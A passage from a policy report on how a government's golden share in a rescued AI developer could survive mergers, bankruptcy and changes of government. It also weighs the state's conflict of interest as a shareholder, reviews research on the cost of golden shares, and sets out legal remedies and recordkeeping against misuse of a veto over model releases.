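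A listed company can keep the share, as Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems do in London. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq also accept companies with unequal voting rights, although they restrict later changes that reduce existing public shareholders' votes. A government rescuing a developer that is already listed should therefore clear the share's terms with the exchange before it pays.

The government may still have to give up some rights. Moelis's founder had an agreement that let him choose members of board committees, but he waived that right in order to comply with stock exchange rules on director independence. Banks selling a developer's shares may ask the government for similar concessions, saying that investors will otherwise pay less. The government can give up a committee seat and still keep a veto over weights.

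### Waiver by a later government

None of these clauses stops a later government from giving up the share, as Britain did with Jaguar. The rescue law can make that harder. The US Constitution gives Congress control over the disposal of federal property, so Congress can forbid the secretary to give up the share except by a set procedure.

Congress cannot let one of its committees veto the surrender. The Supreme Court ruled out that kind of arrangement in INS v. Chadha (1983), because Congress must normally act by passing a law and presenting it to the president. But Congress can require the secretary to give notice and wait:

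> The Secretary may surrender the Share, or permanently waive any of its rights, no sooner than 180 days after sending Congress a public report. The report must explain why the listed dangers no longer justify the right and disclose anything the Company has offered in return. Consent to one request, whether express or by silence, does not waive the right to refuse another.

The waiting period gives opponents time to pass a law that keeps the share, although the president could veto it. A later Congress could also repeal the whole procedure. A secretary who wanted to avoid the procedure could keep the share and approve every request.

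The government could instead give the share to independent trustees. When Reuters listed in 1984, it created a founders share, held by a company run by trustees, to protect the news agency's independence. After the Canadian publisher Thomson bought Reuters in 2008, the trustees held an equivalent share in the combined group. But they had agreed to exempt the Thomson family's company from a rule that barred anyone from owning 15% or more of Reuters. Independent trustees may be less exposed to elections than a minister, but they can also waive a right if they approve of the buyer.

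### Which clause meets which event

| Event | Danger to the share | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment | The company says the vetoes have served their purpose | Public-safety vetoes continue after repayment |
| Redemption | The company cancels the share cheaply | Only the state can choose to end the share |
| Charter amendment | Other shareholders vote the veto away | A separate class, with the veto written as a right of the share |
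| Merger | The state receives cash or a share without vetoes | Consent to any merger that does not preserve the share |
| New parent | The next model belongs to a company outside the veto | An equivalent share in the parent |
| Move to another state | A new charter leaves out the share | Conversions named in the merger clause, with a contract as backup |
| Shareholder lawsuit | A court sets aside the veto or one use of it | Vetoes in the charter, and reasons for each refusal |
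| Bankruptcy filing | A judge ignores a veto over filing | Notice of filing instead of a veto |
| Sale or reorganisation in bankruptcy | The buyer takes the weights, or the plan cancels the share | A federal law that binds every recipient and requires a new share |
| Stock-market listing | The share converts into ordinary stock | No automatic conversion |
| Change of government | A minister surrenders the share | A public report to Congress and a 180-day wait |

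## Using a veto when the state also profits from the company

Even a golden share that survives repayment, mergers and bankruptcy works only if an official is willing to use it. If the state also owns ordinary shares in the developer, it can lose money when that official blocks a release. Some critics of government stakes in AI companies therefore expect the state to be lenient with the companies it partly owns. Others fear that officials will use their power too freely, for purposes unrelated to safety.

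### The conflict, premise by premise

The argument that a state shareholder will be too lenient has three premises:

1. The state owns part of the developer, so it gains when the company's value rises.
2. Refusing a release lowers that value.
3. The officials who decide on releases care about the value of the state's shares.

If all three are true, the state will refuse less often than it would without the shares. Three years after its rescue, the example company is worth $400 billion and the state owns 15% of it. If a refusal cuts the company's value by 10%, shareholders lose $40 billion, including $6 billion for the state.

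Few refusals would cost that much. A 30-day delay might barely move the share price, while a lasting ban on the company's best model could lower it sharply. A refusal could protect the shares if the model would have caused a disaster and years of lawsuits. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, and a cyberattack or an epidemic could do far more harm to everyone else. The state's interest as a shareholder therefore reflects only part of the danger.

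It is harder to know how much officials would care. The $6 billion would not be their own money, and it is less than 0.1% of annual federal spending. But politicians do take credit when the government's shares gain value. In August 2025 President Trump boasted that he had paid nothing for Intel shares worth about $11 billion. A president who has boasted about a stake has a reason to avoid an announcement that would lower its value.

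People with very different politics make this argument. When OpenAI's proposed 5% stake became public, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that the government would have a "vested interest" in deciding whether to limit an OpenAI release. An article in Tech Policy Press warned that a part-owner might also investigate the company less aggressively and hesitate to impose product-liability rules. On the left, an LPE Project article described voluntary stakes as "AI companies bribing Trump to stall regulation" and preferred a stock tax set by law, like the one Senator Sanders proposed. Such a tax would make the bargain public but would not remove the financial interest. A public fund that owned half the example company would lose $20 billion from the same refusal.

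The Substack writer scenarica argues in *The Shareholder's Brake* that the state's conflict of interest is worse in AI than in earlier rescues. A bank's regulator and its shareholders both want the bank to be solvent, and scenarica treats carmakers the same way, but an AI safety official may have to stop a profitable product.

A government that owns part of a carmaker has a financial reason to avoid safety recalls, because they cost the owners money. In 2007 and again in 2010, the US road safety agency considered investigating airbags that had failed to inflate in some of General Motors' small cars, but decided against it. By 2010 the Treasury was GM's largest shareholder. GM began recalling the cars for faulty ignition switches in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares. The agency had made the same choice in 2007, when the government owned no part of GM, so the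 suspicious timing does not establish that ownership influenced the agency. Later inquiries blamed the agency's poor understanding of the airbags and GM's failure to share information. Because regulators also miss dangers for ordinary reasons like these, any effect of ownership is hard to detect.

### How much should the company's losses count?

Suppose a release carries some risk of an accident that would cause $200 billion of damage, and a refusal would cost shareholders $40 billion. An official who weighed only the money would refuse if the expected damage exceeded the losses she counted.

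| Losses the official counts | Cost of refusing | She refuses if the chance of an accident is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% |
| The state's 15% stake | $6 billion | 3% |
| A 50% state stake | $20 billion | 10% |
| All shareholders' losses | $40 billion | 20% |

The stake makes the official more lenient, but that is not necessarily a mistake. An official who ignores shareholders' losses would block a useful model over a tiny risk. The economist Gans (2026), in *Equity as Tribute*, uses this point to argue against a complete ban on passive government stakes. In his model, politicians give shareholders' losses too little weight, and a stake partly corrects this.

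The correction helps only if officials start out undervaluing the company's losses. A rich developer with good lobbyists may already have persuaded them to count those losses in full, in which case a stake would make them too lenient. The $40 billion may also overstate the cost to the country, because rivals would pick up some of the lost customers.

Gans is more worried about how the state gets its shares. A government that can threaten a company with harmful policies can demand cheap shares, or in the extreme case free ones, in return for dropping the threat. The owners' agreement to such a deal is therefore weak evidence that they benefit from it. He recommends a cap on the state's stake and a minimum price equal to what the shares would be worth if the state owned none.

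That minimum would give little protection during a rescue, because the shares might be worth nothing without the state's money. It matters more afterwards. A secretary who can hold up a release could ask for another 2% of the company in return for her consent, so the golden share's terms should forbid her to accept shares or money for giving it.

### Giving up the profit

The state can avoid most of the conflict by holding only the golden share. A share that pays no dividend and has a face value of $1 is worth the same to the state whether the company is worth $400 billion or $360 billion. The state would then have to lend the rescue money. In the example, it would earn interest but miss the $48 billion gain from an equity stake.

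The state could also buy ordinary shares and sell them once the company had recovered, while keeping the golden share. The conflict of interest would then be temporary, but worst just before the sale, when a veto would immediately reduce what the state received. The state could limit this problem by selling a fixed number of shares each month, so that no single sale date mattered much.

A government that taxes the company instead of owning part of it still has a financial interest in its profits. The US corporate tax rate is 21%, so the government already loses revenue when a profitable company earns less. But it also taxes the company's rivals, and their gains can offset some of that loss. Suppose a refusal costs the example company $10 billion in profit and its American rivals gain $8 billion. Taxable profits fall by $2 billion, which reduces tax revenue by about $0.4 billion. The state's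 15% share of the company's lost after-tax profit is almost $1.2 billion. The stake therefore gives the government a reason to favour one developer, in addition to the interest in a profitable industry that it already has through taxation.

That favouritism could go beyond model releases. The American Action Forum warns that companies with government backing could have an advantage in winning government contracts. Private customers might also choose an AI tool for its political connections instead of its quality.

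### Putting the shares in separate hands

A government that wants both the profit and the veto can give them to different bodies. In November 2008 Britain created UK Financial Investments (UKFI) to manage its shares in the banks it had rescued. The Treasury owned UKFI, but UKFI had its own board and staff, who dealt with the banks as a shareholder and prepared the share sales. They were to protect the value of the shares while taking account of financial stability and competition, but not to run the banks day to day. A separate regulator supervised the banks.

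Politicians could still go around UKFI. In January 2012, Royal Bank of Scotland's chief executive, Stephen Hester, gave up a bonus of almost £1 million in shares after the opposition said it would force a parliamentary vote on it. The following year, a parliamentary commission on banking standards described UKFI as a fig leaf for direct government control.

For General Motors, the Obama administration relied on rules instead of a separate company. The government would set any conditions at the start of a rescue, then manage its shares commercially, and it would not put its own employees on the board. A golden share is compatible with these rules because its vetoes are conditions set at the start. But the rules did not bind Congress. In June 2009 GM agreed to keep a parts warehouse in Massachusetts open for more than a year longer after the local congressman, Barney Frank, spoke to its chief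 executive. Frank chaired the House committee that oversaw the financial rescue.

The US government has not separated these roles in its recent deals. The Commerce Department owns the Intel shares, one of its under secretaries exercises the U.S. Steel vetoes, and the department also includes CAISI, which tests AI models. If the commerce secretary decides on releases, as in the draft clauses above, the Treasury or an independent trust should own the state's ordinary shares.

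The two bodies also need an information barrier between them, because the secretary will know about unreleased models and planned refusals. If the shareholding body learned of a refusal and sold shares before the public knew, the state would be trading on inside information. Separation reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't end it, because the president could still pressure both bodies.

Separation may matter to private investors too. Paul (2019), writing for Purdue University, describes research by Kateryna Holland that distinguished political from other government investors in an international sample. Holland said that share price reactions when a government announces an investment show that shareholders are sophisticated about such investments.

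### Vetoes used for jobs, politics or speech

Removing the state's financial interest slightly increases the opposite danger, that officials will use the veto to make the company keep unprofitable operations. The government stopped U.S. Steel from ending work at its Granite City plant, and the cost fell entirely on the company, in which the Treasury had no stake. If officials made the example company keep an office that lost $200 million a year, a state with 15% of the shares would bear $30 million of the annual loss. That would restrain officials only weakly, but a state with only a golden share would bear none of the loss.

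A secretary could misuse a veto over an AI developer by blocking a sale of computing capacity because it would cost jobs in an important state before an election. She could also delay a model because the company's chief executive had criticised the president, or demand changes to the model's answers about the government. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* lists politicised company decisions among the risks of government equity without sufficient constraints. The grounds for refusal drafted earlier would forbid all three uses, but they could be enforced only if somebody discovered the secretary's real reason.

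### R Street's case against state stakes

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued in 2026 that the United States should not take a stake in an AI company, because political influence turns stakes of any size into a means of control. It calls partial equity stakes "golden shares", but its three main examples all concern ordinary stakes, and none involves a veto over a short list of decisions.

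R Street's first example is Deutsche Telekom, which Germany began to privatise in 1996 while keeping a large stake. R Street argues that state backing let the company protect its old copper network from competition, and that German broadband fell behind Scandinavia's as a result. But Norway and Sweden also kept large stakes in their national telephone companies, Telenor and Telia, so state ownership alone can't explain why Germany did worse.

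The Airbus example is stronger. In 2006, problems with the A380, Airbus's largest airliner, delayed the programme by more than two years. R Street puts the initial loss at $7 billion. The French president and the German chancellor became involved in deciding which country's factories would lose jobs. Airbus had divided the work between countries partly for political reasons, and incompatible design software at its French and German sites helped cause the delay. Yet R Street acknowledges that Airbus built competitive aircraft and challenged Boeing, a large success to weigh against the interference.

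France had to buy more than €1 billion of shares to win the Renault vote and soon accepted limits on its voting power, though R Street describes the vote as "limitless political control". A golden share with no general voting rights could not have won that vote.

R Street mentions Granite City more briefly, but it is R Street's only example of a real golden share and supports its case better. The government used its position to keep running a plant that R Street describes as unprofitable, and outsiders had no formal decision to examine.

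R Street's best argument is that people use chatbots to form opinions, so a government with influence over a developer could affect what the public reads. Governments have often pressured broadcasters through licences and regulation, which shows that officials do not need shares to interfere with speech, but an additional power would make it easier. This is a good reason to refuse a general veto over releases and to limit the secretary to a few listed grounds, with no power over opinions. It is a much weaker objection to a veto over transferring weights, because the secretary could use that power without seeing the model's answers to users.

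### What special rights cost companies

Economists have studied whether special rights make companies less valuable, mostly with data on privatised European companies. The largest estimated loss comes from Boardman and Laurin, who in 2000 studied 99 companies that governments in several countries had sold through share offerings between 1980 and 1995. After allowing for industry, country, size of the sale and other factors, they found that companies with a golden share returned 53 to 62 percentage points less to investors over the first three years than companies without one.

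That figure could mean that the companies disappointed investors, or that governments had sold other companies' shares more cheaply. It does not mean that a golden share halves a company's value, because if investors had correctly predicted its cost, they would have paid less for the shares at the start and earned normal returns afterwards.

Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a consultants' study for the European Commission, reviewed that research and added two tests. The first compared six companies, including Volkswagen, KPN and BAA, with similar companies elsewhere. Some did worse, especially in their operations, but others did better on some measures, and Oxera called the results inconclusive. In the second test, Oxera found no general rise in share prices when governments or courts moved to end the special rights, although investors may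 have already expected the news.

Oxera's other test looked at the British electricity and water companies whose golden shares ended in 1995. The takeovers that followed brought shareholders large gains, and share prices also rose at companies that had not yet received a bid. This is good evidence that the 15% limit on shareholdings had kept buyers away. It provides little evidence about a veto over releases or weights, because Oxera distinguishes limits on who may own a company from rights over its management decisions, whose cost depends on how well officials use them. The Commission was suing governments over special rights when it paid for the study, which did not measure the public benefits of those rights in any detail.

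*Reluctant privatization* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2006) reached a more favourable result, finding no discount for golden shares. It also found that companies in which the state controlled more votes were worth more relative to their private peers. The study paired each of 141 companies that governments in developed countries had privatised before 1997 with a private company, usually of similar size and in the same industry and country. It then compared their 1996 to 2000 market-to-book ratios, which divide the market value of a company's shares by their value in its accounts.

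The paper's explanation for the higher value of companies the state still controlled was that the state was more likely to rescue them. During the period, seven of those 49 companies (14.29%) received a bailout, compared with six of the 92 others (6.52%), so the comparison rests on very few cases. If this explanation is right, investors were paying for the chance of another rescue rather than for better management.

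*Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2008), the published version of the research, maps who controlled the 141 companies and no longer tries to estimate how state control affects value. It finds that governments still had large voting stakes or golden shares in 62.4% of the companies at the end of 2000. In this version, companies with higher market-to-book ratios tended to have smaller state holdings, the reverse of the earlier pattern, but it warns against inferring a cause. Neither version found a clear link between golden shares and company value.

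Evidence from the recent American deals consists mostly of share prices. Schaeffer's Investment Research (2026), a trading newsletter, reports that MP Materials rose 50%, Lithium Americas 23.3% and Intel 5.5% on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026) reports that by late August 2026, Intel had gained more than 300% in a year and MP Materials 87% since its deal. Lithium Americas fell by about half, according to the investment bank Jefferies, which concluded that the state's presence alone is a poor predictor of a company's share price.

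These figures do not isolate the effect of a stake. The Defense Department also guaranteed MP Materials a minimum price for its products, for example. A rise could also mean that investors expected the government to favour the company, which is what critics fear. The U.S. Steel golden share offers no comparable evidence, because Nippon Steel owns all the ordinary shares and they have no market price.

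None of this research covers a veto over a company's products. *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism* (2026), a briefing from ECGI, a European research network on corporate governance, notes that golden shares may affect a company's cost of capital and create uncertainty about takeovers. There is too little evidence to say how much a narrow veto would cost an AI developer.

### Remedies for the company and its shareholders

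In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act lets a court set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, and order an agency that has delayed unreasonably to make a decision. But government lawyers could argue that a secretary who refuses consent is acting as a shareholder, not as a regulator. The rescue law should therefore state that the Act applies to every decision made under the golden share.

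The law should also give the decision to a named officer other than the president. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president's own decisions. U.S. Steel would face that obstacle in court if President Trump himself refused consent.

The company could instead sue for breach of contract. Large contract claims normally go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but usually cannot order the government to give its consent. Full compensation would also create a new conflict, because a secretary who might have to justify a $40 billion payment would rarely refuse anything. A quick court order allowing the release would serve the company better and cost the public less.

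If officials used the veto to punish speech, the company would have a First Amendment claim. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to drop it because of its views on guns. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that such coercion, if proved, would be unconstitutional. The company would still need evidence of the officials' motive.

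Other shareholders have weaker remedies. Delaware law imposes duties on controlling shareholders, but since 2025 a holder without majority control has normally needed at least a third of the votes and power over management to count as one. The state's 15% would not be enough. Shareholders could ask to inspect the company's records or sue directors who gave in to an improper demand. The directors would have a good defence if they could show that resisting would have harmed the company more than complying.

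In the European Union, a blocked buyer can complain to the Commission. The competition lawyers Nourry and Jung discuss Article 21 of the EU's merger regulation, which stops governments from obstructing large cross-border mergers except to protect legitimate interests such as public security. In 2022 the Commission used Article 21 against Hungary, which had vetoed an Austrian insurer's purchase of a Dutch company's Hungarian business. Article 21 does not help a company when the state has refused to let it release a model.

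All these remedies have practical weaknesses. A model may be a company's best for only a month or two, so winning in court a year later helps little. The company may also prefer to give in quietly if it wants government contracts.

### Records that would reveal misuse

A deadline and written reasons expose some kinds of misuse. If the secretary refuses a model that CAISI found safe, a judge can test her reasons. If she keeps asking for more information about one company's models, the delay will be visible from the dates of her requests.

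Excessive leniency is harder to detect, because a company that gets consent for a dangerous model has no reason to complain. The secretary should therefore publish her reasons for consenting as well as for refusing, and list the requests that were approved because she missed a deadline. Readers could then compare each decision with CAISI's finding and with the dates when the state sold shares.

Outsiders need to examine individual cases to tell whether the state's stake influences the secretary's decisions, because counting refusals would not be enough. At six reviews a year, she would decide 60 cases in a decade. If the stake halved the share of models she refused, from 10% to 5%, the expected number of refusals would fall from six to three, a difference nobody could reliably tell from chance.

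The largest gap in a published list of formal refusals is informal requests. The commerce secretary protected Granite City with a telephone call, which such a list would not have included. In 2009 the special inspector general for the US financial rescue examined whether outside pressure had influenced which banks received money. He found no sign that it had changed a decision, but agencies had not always recorded calls and meetings, and he recommended that they do so.

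A golden share's terms could require the same:

> The Secretary shall record every communication between the Company and any federal official, including the President and members of Congress, about a decision that requires consent. The Secretary shall publish each decision within 30 days, including consent by silence, with the reasons, the technical finding and a list of these communications. The Secretary may withhold only details whose publication would create a listed danger or reveal trade secrets, and shall give the complete record to the Government Accountability Office.

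The company should have to keep its own log and send it to the same office. If an official leaves a call out of the government's record, auditors can find it in the company's. This check would fail if both sides wanted to hide the call, so the law should also protect employees who report an unrecorded request.
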